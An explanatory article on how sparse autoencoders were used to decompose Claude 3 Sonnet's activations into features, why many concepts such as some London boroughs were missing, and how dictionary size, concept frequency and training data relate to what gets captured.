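# Missing features and training costs in the sparse autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet

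## What Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet

Claude 3 Sonnet is a large language model that Anthropic, an American company, released on 4 March 2024 as the medium-sized model in its range. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token comes next. In between, it turns each token into long lists of numbers that nobody can read directly. In May 2024 Anthropic's interpretability team tried to break these lists down into features, each matching a recognisable concept, with a tool called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported millions of features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge and one for references to Rosalind Franklin. It also reported that many were missing. The largest set had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, though the model could list them all. When Anthropic announced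 the work, it warned that finding a full set this way would take far more computation than training the model had. This leaves open how much of what the model represents the team missed, and what it would take to find the rest.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neural network is a stack of layers. When the network processes a token, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, at each layer. In many layers the entries of that vector are called neurons, and the obvious way to interpret the network is to look for the kind of text that makes each neuron fire.

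Interpreting a language model one neuron at a time works badly because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An older image-recognition model has a neuron that fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars.

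The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a concept or property that the model itself represents, and most researchers assume that it is a direction in the space of activations. An activation is then the sum of the directions of all the features present in the text, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Using them causes interference, since the presence of one feature looks like the faint presence of others. If each feature is rare, interference stays low because two features that overlap seldom appear together.

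Elhage and colleagues showed this on a tiny network that had to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers said they did not know how far these results carry over to real networks.

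If it does carry over, there should be far fewer features active at any moment than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than patterns of active features, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) sets out. This ordering fits language reasonably well, since a word in a given sentence involves only a handful of the enormous number of topics that text can be about.

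Bricken and colleagues tried to train a model without superposition by forcing very few neurons to be active at once, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. They explain the result with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, which never occur together and are each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires for A alone, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens in the other cases, for an average loss (the error that training reduces) of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is polysemantic and fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. The team therefore left the model unchanged and decomposed its activations after training.

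### How a sparse autoencoder takes an activation apart

The general method, dictionary learning, looks for a large set of directions such that every activation is roughly a sum of a few of them. Working out thousands of unknown quantities from a much shorter list of numbers is possible only because nearly all the unknowns are zero, and even then the exact problem is intractable at scale. An SAE gives an approximate solution using much less compute. Bricken and colleagues preferred it to stronger methods partly because it works on very large datasets, and partly because a stronger method might recover features that the model itself cannot extract.

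An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation **x**, with D entries, into F numbers, where F is much larger than D:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + a_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, F$$

The decoder tries to rebuild the activation from those numbers:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1 \mathbf{d}_1 + f_2 \mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F \mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{c}$$

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, averaged over many activations:

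$$\text{loss} = \lvert \hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x} \rvert^2 + \lambda \left( f_1 \lvert \mathbf{d}_1 \rvert + f_2 \lvert \mathbf{d}_2 \rvert + \dots + f_F \lvert \mathbf{d}_F \rvert \right)$$

Upright bars stand for the length of a vector.

Each of the F units is called a latent and is meant to capture one feature. The full set of latents is the dictionary, and F is its width. Anthropic's papers also call the latents "features", which blurs the difference between what the model represents and what the SAE learned.

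In a toy example, suppose activations have two entries and the SAE has three latents, which researchers have labelled "bridge", "San Francisco" and "Korean text". Their decoder columns $\mathbf{d}_i$, the directions they add to the reconstruction, are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). Each encoder row $\mathbf{e}_i$ has the same entries as the matching decoder column, each encoder bias $a_i$ is −0.1, and the decoder bias $\mathbf{c}$ is zero. A sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge produces the activation **x** = (1.2, 0.8).

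The encoder multiplies each row by the activation entry by entry, sums the products and adds the bias. "Bridge" comes to 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1 and "San Francisco" to 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. "Korean text" comes to −1.46, which the ReLU function sets to zero because it is negative, so only the other two latents are active. The decoder adds 1.1 times (1, 0) to 0.7 times (0, 1) and gets (1.1, 0.7), which differs from the true activation by 0.1 in each entry. The squared error, the first term of the loss, is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02.

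The second term is the L1 penalty, which keeps the number of active latents down. It adds up the activity of all latents, each multiplied by the length of its decoder column, here 1. The penalty's weight, λ, is 0.2, so the term comes to 0.2 × (1.1 + 0.7) = 0.36, and the whole loss is 0.38. A perfect reconstruction would need activities of 1.2 and 0.8. Its error would be zero, but its penalty, and therefore its whole loss, would be 0.40, so training favors the slightly wrong reconstruction. Because of this effect, called shrinkage, an SAE trained with an L1 penalty underestimates how active features are, even when it has found the right directions.

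The decoder length is in the formula to close a loophole. Without it, the "bridge" latent could halve its activity to 0.55, double its decoder column to (2, 0), and produce the same reconstruction at half the penalty. With the length included, 0.55 × 2 is 1.1 again and nothing is gained. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), which set out the training recipe a month before the Sonnet paper, singled this out as probably the most important change since 2023, when the team had held every decoder column at length one. For Sonnet the team set λ to 5, after rescaling the activations so that their average squared length equalled D. (In two dimensions a penalty that heavy would silence every latent.)

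### The three dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the same layer of the model. They call them 1M, 4M and 34M.

| Dictionary | Latents | Dead | Alive (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

In all three autoencoders, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. In the largest, that is less than one latent in 100,000. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, meaning that the squared error was at most 35% of the activations' total variation around their average. This error is much larger than the error in the toy case.

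A latent was counted as dead if it did not fire once over a sample of 10 million tokens. Most dead latents use computation during training but describe nothing. The 34M dictionary is 32 times as wide as the 1M one but has only about 11 times as many live latents, because a larger share of its latents are dead. A useful latent for something that occurs once in 50 million tokens would probably also be counted as dead.

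The share of dead latents seems to have grown with scale. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues "resampled" dead latents, resetting them during training to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing poorly. By April 2024 Anthropic had dropped resampling, because its new recipe left less than 1% of latents dead at the end of training, and the team had scaled to single-digit millions of latents without trouble. On Sonnet, the same recipe left about a third of the latents dead in the 4M dictionary and about two thirds in the 34M dictionary. The team expected better training to reduce this share.

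Anthropic trained all three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream is the running sum of the outputs of all earlier layers, and each layer reads from it and adds to it. It has fewer entries than the layers of neurons between the attention steps (the multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs), so an SAE on it takes less compute to train and run. Using the residual stream also eases a problem the team calls cross-layer superposition, in which a model spreads one feature over several layers. The stream adds those layers' contributions together, so an SAE there can find the whole feature, provided no later layer holds part of it. The team also expected the middle of the model, away from both the raw input and the final choice of word, to hold the most abstract concepts.

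The entries of the residual stream are not neurons, and there is no reason to expect any single entry to be interpretable. The latents could still have been copies of neurons in earlier layers, which would have made training the autoencoders pointless. The team checked this on a random sample of latents from the 1M dictionary. For 82% of them, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent.

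Anthropic trained the SAEs on text that resembled part of Sonnet's own training text. It included no images and none of the conversations between a human and an assistant that Anthropic had used to finetune the model, although the model under study was the finetuned version that customers were using. Many latents still responded to pictures of their subject, and some fired reliably on chat-formatted prompts. But a feature that was active only in conversations would have been unlikely to get its own latent.

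For commercial and safety reasons, Anthropic withheld the model's size, left the units off some plots and showed text with a simplified tokenizer. D and the ratio of latents to dimensions are therefore not public. The 2023 work used 512 neurons and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, or up to 256 latents per neuron. Anthropic retired Sonnet on 21 July 2025, according to its *Model deprecations* page, and requests to retired models fail, so nobody outside the company can now test Sonnet's knowledge.

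### What a complete dictionary would be

Anthropic's interpretability team first published the paper on its website, Transformer Circuits Thread, on 21 May 2024. A version posted to the preprint server arXiv in May 2026 added an abstract, which gives "our suite of features is incomplete" as a significant limitation. "Incomplete" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for each is different.

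In one sense, a dictionary is incomplete if some concepts have no latent, as in the borough search. This is close to the definition in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), where Leask, Bussmann and colleagues call a set of units complete if it contains all the necessary features. They separate completeness from two other requirements, that the set be unique and that its units be indivisible. A dictionary could be complete and still fail both.

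The reconstruction can also leave something out. This is related to missing latents, but either problem can occur without the other. Removing the "San Francisco" latent from the toy SAE raises the squared error from 0.02 to 0.65, but even with every latent in place there was some error because of shrinkage. An SAE can also reconstruct activations perfectly without finding any concepts. If each entry of the activation has two latents, one for its positive values and one for its negative values, the decoder can copy every activation exactly. The L1 penalty is meant to discourage that solution. In a subtler case from the Sonnet paper, a dictionary with no latent for New York City could still carry the information if it had one latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state. A missing latent therefore doesn't prove that the information is missing, and an SAE that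 explains 65% of the variance hasn't necessarily found 65% of the concepts.

Features are missing in a last sense because the dictionaries cover only Sonnet's middle layer. Even a perfect dictionary for that layer would leave out whatever the model computes afterwards. Anthropic later built tools that cover more of a model. *Circuit Tracing*, from 2025, describes a "cross-layer transcoder" that replaces the MLPs of an 18-layer language model so that researchers can follow the steps of a computation across layers. The Sonnet dictionaries weren't meant to do that, and Templeton and colleagues thought them far from complete even for the layer they covered.

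## Searching the dictionary for concepts the model knows

The most direct way to find gaps in a dictionary is to pick something the model clearly knows and look for a latent that represents it. Templeton and colleagues did this for several families of concepts. They gave Sonnet a short prompt naming each concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and identified the five latents most active on the last token. Sonnet then described what each of these latents responds to, and a human rater judged whether any description identified the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing the latent responds to.

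A latent counted only if its description singled out the concept rather than just mentioning it. A latent described as "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not count as one for Feynman, because he is only an example. "Mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would barely pass. Most cases were clearer than these.

The team confirmed that Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them. In the 34M dictionary, they found latents for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs, or around 19. They concluded that the model contains many more features than they had found, and that larger dictionaries might extract some of them.

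Sonnet knew the boroughs well enough to list them, but that doesn't show that it represents each one separately in the middle layer, the only layer the dictionary covers. The search could also have missed latents that exist, and a dictionary can represent a borough without giving it its own latent.

### What the search could have overlooked

Up to 300 latents are active on an average token, so the five most active are a small selection, and many of them can be latents that respond to the wording. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active latent in the 34M dictionary is the one for the bridge itself. The next four respond to the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and names of landmarks. Looking at only five latents could therefore have missed a borough latent that fired slightly more weakly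 and ranked sixth.

When the team looked for latents related to safety, the most active ones often had to do with syntax, punctuation or single words. They got better results by using several prompts on the same subject, keeping only the latents that fired on all of them, and discarding any that also fired on contrasting prompts. The concept search, as they describe it, had no such filter.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* gives another example of how far down the ranking a relevant latent can be. Sonnet completed a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Switching off latents one at a time showed that those for the Los Angeles Lakers, California and Los Angeles were among the five that mattered most for the answer, "Sacramento". Ranked by activity across the prompt, they came 70th, 97th and 162nd. A latent for a borough should rank higher, since the borough's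 name is in the prompt, whereas Sonnet had to infer California. But the California latent fires most strongly on the text *after* the word "California", and a borough latent that behaved this way would be easy to miss on the last token of a prompt.

The descriptions can also be wrong. In August 2024 Anthropic reported that a latent often fires on one prompt but not on another that fits its description equally well. A "flower" latent might fire on one kind of flower but not another. In such cases, either the latent or its description is imprecise, and it is hard to tell which. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found some automated descriptions too general. An overly general description would make the borough search miss a latent. If a latent fired only for Camden but Sonnet described it as "areas of London", the rater would have to reject it.

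Other errors would make the count too high. The rater accepted latents for part of a concept, so one for Hackney's nightlife could count as a latent for Hackney. A latent can also have a sensible description without matching a direction that the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, but kept the decoder directions close to their random starting values. The latents scored 0.87 on an automated test of interpretability, against 0.90 for those of ordinary autoencoders.

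The 60% figure could be too high or too low. But search errors alone are unlikely to explain it, because the same procedure nearly always found latents for chemical elements that are common in text and failed for rare ones. Random mistakes by the rater or in the descriptions wouldn't produce that pattern.

### Concepts spread over several latents

Even if the search was right and 13 boroughs had no latent of their own, the dictionary may still contain the information about them, just as two broader latents could together identify New York City.

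Five latents could together distinguish all 32 London boroughs. Each would be active for a different half of them, such as those south of the Thames or those on the edge of the city. Because each latent is on or off, the five can form 2⁵ = 32 patterns, one for each borough. But none of the five descriptions would name a borough, so the search would count all 32 as missing.

Nobody has shown that Sonnet's dictionaries represent concepts with combinations of latents. The L1 penalty discourages this because it is usually smaller for one dedicated latent than for several partial ones that add up to the same direction. But a dictionary with no latent available for Camden may still lower its reconstruction error by using a combination. Anyone searching the latents' descriptions for Camden would then need to know which combination to look for.

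### Whether a latent fires whenever its concept appears

A successful search shows only that a latent fires on one short prompt. It doesn't establish the latent's specificity (the probability that the concept is present when the latent fires) or its sensitivity (the probability that the latent fires when the concept is present). The Sonnet paper measured specificity for a few latents but reported little about sensitivity beyond a check that the Golden Gate Bridge latent fired on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

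Three members of the team studied sensitivity again in July 2024, in one of Anthropic's informal research updates. They used the Sonnet paper's first four example latents, which were for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. For each concept, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a newer model, rated the relevance of 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens on a scale from 0 to 10. Different versions of Claude gave mostly similar ratings, and the researchers' spot checks supported them. The Golden Gate Bridge appeared too rarely in the sample to give enough data, which left three concepts.

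The researchers counted a latent as firing if it was active on any token in the snippet. Even by this generous rule, the three latents mostly did not fire on text about their concept. The brain-sciences latent did not fire on a passage Claude had rated 10, about how scar tissue stops nerve fibres from regrowing in the central nervous system. The tourist-attractions latent missed a description of Angkor Wat, and the transit latent missed a discussion of ring roads and tunnel-boring machines.

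Other latents in the dictionaries did better, though not always in a useful way. The latent that fired on the most brain-science snippets seemed to respond to experimental methods in studies of people, whether or not the studies were about brains. The researchers could not interpret the best latent for transit. For tourist attractions, a latent for the history of such places fired on every snippet rated 9 or 10, but it missed some when the researchers included snippets with lower ratings.

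Where the original latents did not fire, the team could often find others that covered some of the missed cases, such as one that fires very close to the word "brain". For each concept, they also looked at the 50 latents that fired on the most snippets. The snippets fell into several types, with different latents active on each. This suggests that Sonnet's dictionaries represent a broad topic with a family of latents, as in the New York City example. But the team could not account for every clear instance of a concept this way. They thought that, at worst, the dictionaries still failed to capture the breadth of what Sonnet knows about important topics. They had tested only three concepts and asked readers to treat the update like remarks at a lab meeting.

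A milder explanation is that "brain sciences" was too broad a label for that latent. Tian and colleagues avoided labels by giving a language model 15 passages on which a latent had fired, having it write 10 new ones with the same properties, and counting how often the latent fired on those. They tested 2,061 latents from a dictionary of about a million, trained on Gemma 2 2B, and most did well. Of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. Poorly written passages don't explain the failures, because human judges who compared 62 of the missed passages with a latent's real examples called 79% of them indistinguishable, compared with 83% for genuine examples.

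Taken together, the two studies suggest that much of the inactivity Anthropic found occurred because the labels were broader than the latents. A latent for one particular way of writing about brains would pass Tian and colleagues' test and fail Anthropic's. This only partly answers the question about the boroughs, because Tian and colleagues excluded latents with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and many borough latents would probably be that rare. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries got wider in all seven types of autoencoder they compared. A larger dictionary might therefore do better in a concept search even though its individual latents are less reliable.

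### Board games with a known answer

No one has a full list of what Sonnet's middle layer represents, but researchers can come closer to one for models trained on board games. Othello-GPT is a small language model trained to predict legal moves in Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board and flip the discs they capture. Its training data contained only lists of moves, yet researchers can read the state of the board from its activations with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that learn from labelled examples to detect one chosen property. If a probe can detect a property, that confirms the layer holds the information, a check that the London test lacks.

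Templeton and colleagues cite an early test from 2024, on an Othello model of this kind, as a case of autoencoders failing to learn expected features. Each of the 64 squares can be empty, hold the current player's disc or hold the opponent's, which makes 192 facts. A fact counted as detected if its probe scored a board where the fact was true above one where it was false more than 90% of the time. Probes detected 180 of the facts, all except the 12 about the four central squares. In an autoencoder with 1,024 latents, only 9 latents met that standard for any of the facts, and all 9 detected whether a square was empty. The reconstruction explained 83% of the variance, more than the minimum of 65% that Anthropic gave for Sonnet. Training on earlier layers, with separate weights for the encoder and decoder, raised the count to 33.

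That is still under a fifth of the facts, but the test assumes that the model's own features are about single squares. Some latents tracked larger patterns, including one that fired when five squares in a line were all white. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports better results for Othello-GPT. Its dictionaries had latents for every type of feature that earlier work had found, such as a particular square holding an opponent's piece or being a legal move. This standard is much easier to meet because one latent of each type is enough. A dictionary with a latent for Camden and no other borough would meet it for the boroughs of London.

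Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, asked separately whether a fact has its own latent and whether the dictionary contains the information. They trained over 500 autoencoders on a chess model and as many on Othello-GPT. They listed 768 facts for chess (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and 128 for Othello (two colours on 64 squares).

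Their first score takes the F1 score of the single latent that best detects each fact and averages these over all the facts. F1 combines specificity and sensitivity, and is 1 for a perfect detector. The second score can use several latents for each fact. From 1,000 games, the researchers collected every latent that was right about some fact at least 95% of the time it fired. On 1,000 new games, they predicted that a fact was true whenever any of the latents collected for it fired, and compared the resulting board with the real one.

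| Best F1 score in Karvonen and colleagues | Chess | Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Single latent for each fact | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Several latents together | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The top row is an average quality, so it doesn't mean that about half the facts had a latent. A latent that fired only when there was a knight on f3, but on just a third of such boards, would score 0.5. A search for dedicated latents would count many facts like this as missing, even though several latents together recover most of the board. Here narrow latents each cover some of the positions with a knight on f3 and together cover them all, whereas in the New York City case two broad latents overlap on one city.

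The joint scores were close to zero when the researchers trained autoencoders on a model with random weights, so the method was picking up something the models had learned. But in chess, the gap between 0.85 and 0.98 suggests that some information was missing altogether. Combining the latents also required 1,000 games with known boards, and a researcher who has those games could train a probe instead and get a better result.

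Later autoencoder designs do not seem to have made much difference to this. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) repeated both measurements on the chess model and found fairly similar best scores for all the designs it compared.

### Tests on invented features

In the board-game studies, people still chose which facts to look for. Researchers can avoid this by building artificial activations from features they invented, instead of using a language model, so that they know every feature in the data.

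In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) put 16,384 features into a space of 768 dimensions. Some features depended on others, as "golden retriever" depends on "dog", and some were much more common than others. They then trained autoencoders with only 4,096 latents, because dictionaries for real models are probably also too small. This left at least 12,288 features without a latent of their own. They scored each latent on how well it detected the feature closest to it. The best type of autoencoder reached an average F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.97. Letting more latents be active at once raised sensitivity but lowered specificity.

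A dictionary may fail on a real model because the model's features aren't directions at all. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built their features as directions, so they attribute the failures they found to the autoencoders' design and training. Their result doesn't rule out the first explanation for real models, where both problems could occur together. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also found, in theory and in artificial data, that autoencoders generally recover all the true features only when those features are extremely sparse.

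Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained autoencoders with 3,200 latents, enough for one per feature, and aimed for the same number of active latents as active features. When all features were equally common, the TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for every activation, recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a similar design that fixes the number only on average, matched 3 of the 3,200 features.

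The researchers then varied how common the features were, from about one activation in 16 to one in 300,000. All four designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and the other three between 7% and 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were the most common ones, and almost none were rare. These percentages don't carry over to Sonnet, because its activations have a different structure and its dictionaries used the L1 penalty, which none of the four designs did. The results do show that an autoencoder can explain as much variance as Anthropic reported and still miss most of the features.

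## How rare a concept each dictionary could capture

In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, almost all the features that the autoencoders recovered were common. Templeton and colleagues found a similar pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet and estimated how often a concept has to appear in text before a dictionary of a given size is likely to have a latent for it.

The researchers used 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods (fruits and vegetables). They focused on concepts with single-word names that have few other common meanings, and aimed for a wide range from common words to rare ones. To estimate each concept's frequency, they searched a stand-in for the autoencoders' training text for the name with a space on either side. They then examined how a concept's frequency related to whether each of the three dictionaries had a latent for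 it.

A concept's chance of having a latent rose gradually with its frequency, from low for rare concepts to high for common ones. The threshold frequency, above which a concept was more than 50% likely to have a latent, was lower in the larger dictionaries and roughly the same in all four categories. A city and a vegetable that came up equally often therefore had about the same chance.

### One over the number of live latents

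In each dictionary, the threshold frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents.

| Dictionary | Live latents | One over that number | Reach relative to 1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1.03 million | 1 in 1.03 million tokens | 1 |
| 4M | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens | 2.7 |
| 34M | 11.7 million | 1 in 11.7 million tokens | 11.4 |

The 34M dictionary is 32 times as wide as the 1M one, but it captured concepts only about 11 times as rare. If all its latents had been alive and the pattern had held, the threshold would have been near one in 34 million tokens.

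The team also multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of live latents in the dictionary. A concept that occurs once in 2.7 million tokens scores about 0.4 for the 1M dictionary, 1 for the 4M and 4.3 for the 34M. When a concept's chance of having a latent is plotted against this score, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincide in a single S-shape. So that chance depended on the concept's frequency and the number of live latents, and hardly at all on other differences between the dictionaries.

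The count of live latents is less certain for the 34M dictionary than for the others, because the test for dead latents covered only 10 million tokens. A latent that fires at random once in 11.7 million tokens on average has a 43% chance of not firing in that sample. The chance is higher in real text, where mentions of a rare subject tend to cluster. Some of the 65% of latents that the team counted as dead may therefore represent rare concepts. The 1M dictionary hardly has this problem, because a latent at its threshold should fire about ten times in 10 million tokens.

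### Once in a billion tokens

Templeton and colleagues used the pattern to estimate how large a dictionary would have to be to capture even rarer concepts. They expected that a dictionary would need on the order of a billion live latents to have one specific to a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. That is about 85 times as many live latents as the 34M dictionary had. If only 35% of latents were alive, as in that dictionary, the total width would have to be about 2.9 billion. They also expected the amount of training text to grow in proportion to the number of features.

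This estimate is a long extrapolation, because the three dictionaries span a factor of 11 in live latents and the estimate goes a further factor of 85 beyond the largest. A dictionary of that size would also need a longer test for dead latents, since a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens has only about a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of 10 million.

The estimate applies only to latents dedicated to one concept, because a smaller dictionary might still represent that concept with a combination of broader latents.

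### Why common concepts would come first

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) uses a simple model to explain why an autoencoder with too few latents would use them on common features. In this model, each feature is either fully present or absent, and features don't overlap. Each time a feature is present and has no latent, the squared error is 1. A latent removes that error but adds a sparsity penalty of λ, which is less than 1. A latent for a feature that is present a fraction p of the time therefore lowers the average loss by p(1 − λ), so the loss is lowest when the N available latents go to the N most common features.

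This gives the order but not the threshold, which depends on how quickly features become rarer down the list. Templeton and colleagues speculated about a link to Zipf's law, which holds roughly for words and many other things. Under this law, the nth most common item is about 1/n as frequent as the most common one. If features follow it, and the most common feature has frequency C, then the rarest feature in a dictionary of N latents has frequency C/N, so ten times as many latents would reach concepts ten times as rare.

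The measured thresholds have this form, with C slightly below 1. Taken literally, this would mean that the most common feature is present on nearly every token, the second most common on nearly half of them, and so on. Zipf's law alone doesn't explain why C is close to 1.

Michaud and colleagues partly checked this using Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders that Google trained on its Gemma 2 models. They ranked latents by how often they fire and measured how steeply the frequencies fall between the 100th and 10,000th latents. Under Zipf's law, the slope would be −1 on a plot with logarithmic axes. They found −0.74 in a dictionary of about 16,000 latents and −0.57 in one of about 32,000. If features at Sonnet's scale followed the −0.74 slope, ten times as many latents would reach concepts only about 5.5 times as rare. Capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would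 then require about 5 billion live latents.

The thresholds for Sonnet are better evidence about Sonnet, and they fit a slope close to −1 over the range the team tested. Michaud and colleagues also warn that the firing rates of latents may not match the frequencies of the underlying features, because one latent can take over part of another's role or represent a combination of features. In their model of how autoencoders use extra capacity, new latents can also divide up common multidimensional features, and the dictionary then captures fewer rare features than its size suggests.

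Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) proved a more general result in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is the sum of a limited number of features from one fixed list, and that any two features sometimes occur apart. Under these assumptions, a dictionary of m latents whose reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best possible must recover any feature whose frequency is large enough compared with the combined frequency of all features outside the m most common.

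The theorem supports the idea that common features come first, but it guarantees far fewer of them than one per latent. If the nth feature's frequency is proportional to 1/n^α, with α above 1, the number of guaranteed features grows as m^(1 − 1/α), where m is the number of latents. When α is 2, this is the square root of m, so a dictionary of a million latents is guaranteed to recover only about a thousand features, up to a constant factor. As α approaches 1, the value in Zipf's law, the guarantee shrinks to almost nothing. The researchers found that autoencoders recovered a much larger share in simulations, and they think a stronger theorem may be possible. The claim that N live latents reach about the N most common concepts is so far based on measurement.

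### Problems with counting words

The measurement depends on a text search, which can overcount a concept whose name has other meanings. Templeton and colleagues give the example of the element lead, whose name is also a common verb, so the search makes the metal look far more common than it is. A dictionary with no latent for the metal then seems to be missing a common concept. Choosing words with few other meanings reduces the problem.

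The search can also undercount. It requires a space on both sides of a name, so it misses "cadmium" before a comma or a full stop. It also misses plurals, most names in other languages, and passages that describe a thing without naming it, although many of Sonnet's latents respond to a concept in several languages. If the search found only half of all mentions, the true threshold frequencies would be twice the measured ones, which would put them above one divided by the number of live latents.

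An error like this would shift all three curves by the same factor, so it wouldn't change how they compare. The finding that the threshold falls in proportion to the number of live latents is therefore more reliable than the threshold's exact value.

A larger dictionary also contains more latents that could match a concept by chance. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared latents with labelled attributes of birds in photographs, and even untrained autoencoders scored steadily better as they grew from 128 to 4,096 latents. The Sonnet search should be less prone to chance matches, because it considered only five latents for each concept whatever the dictionary's size, and a person had to accept a description of one of them. The bird study also found a gap much like Sonnet's, since no latent was dedicated to purple underparts, which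 very few of the pictured birds have.

It is harder to tell whether the pattern extends beyond nouns. Searching for a word can't measure how often deception or sarcasm occurs, since a passage can be deceptive without using any particular word. Unlike a name, a broad subject may have no single frequency to compare with the threshold. The follow-up work on brain sciences and transit suggests that a dictionary covers such a subject with many latents, each for a different kind of passage.

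Whether a feature gets a latent probably also depends on its strength, not only its frequency. Michaud and colleagues assume that every feature has the same strength, but real features vary. Suppose a feature of strength s appears alone, and the autoencoder has an L1 penalty with weight λ. Without a latent, the loss is s². With one, shrinkage makes the best activity s − λ/2, and the loss falls by (s − λ/2)². In the earlier toy example, where λ was 0.2, the loss falls by 0.81 for a feature of strength 1 and by 0.16 for one of strength 0.5. The weaker feature would have to be about five times as common to be equally worth a latent. A weak abstract feature could therefore be missing from a dictionary that has latents for cities that appear much less often. The four categories can't be used to test this, because they contain only names of concrete things.

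The frequency study may also explain why the team found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. The names of the other 40% may have been rarer than the 34M dictionary's threshold. But the team reported no frequencies for the boroughs, and some borough names, such as Barking and Sutton, have other common uses.

### Whose training data matters

The threshold could come from the autoencoder's training text, the language model's, or both. If a concept is rare in the autoencoder's training text, giving it a latent does little to reduce the autoencoder's training loss. If it is rare in the language model's training text, the model may never form a clear direction for it, and then no autoencoder could find one. Anthropic trained the Sonnet dictionaries on a text mixture very similar to the model's pretraining mixture, so a word that was rare in one was rare in the other. Templeton and colleagues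 said they could not tell how much each mattered.

Researchers could find more rare concepts by training the autoencoder on text where those concepts are common, but only if the threshold depends on the autoencoder's training data rather than the model's.

Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial data, with no language model involved, and the autoencoders missed rare features. An autoencoder's training data can therefore be enough on its own to make it miss them.

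*SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an online post with preliminary results, adds evidence from a real model. It studied a direction that earlier researchers had linked to refusing requests in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. An autoencoder trained on the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, could not rebuild this direction from a few interpretable latents. Another autoencoder for the same model, trained on chat data, did better. The model already had the direction, so the model's own training data can't explain the first autoencoder's failure. This is a reason to suspect gaps in the Sonnet dictionaries, which Anthropic trained without any text formatted as a chat between a human and an assistant.

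Nobody appears to have repeated the four-category study on an open model. The closest measurement is in *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024), which used Gemma 2B, a small model from Google. The researchers grouped the tokens in a set of physics papers by frequency. For each group, they measured the share of tokens that were in at least one latent's top ten, meaning the ten tokens that the latent most strongly pushes the model to output. They compared two dictionaries with 16,384 latents each, and the one further trained on physics-related web text covered many more of the rare tokens than the one further trained on general web text. Here too, the model stayed the same and only the autoencoder's data changed. But the researchers measured which tokens the latents promote, which isn't the same as measuring which concepts the latents fire on.

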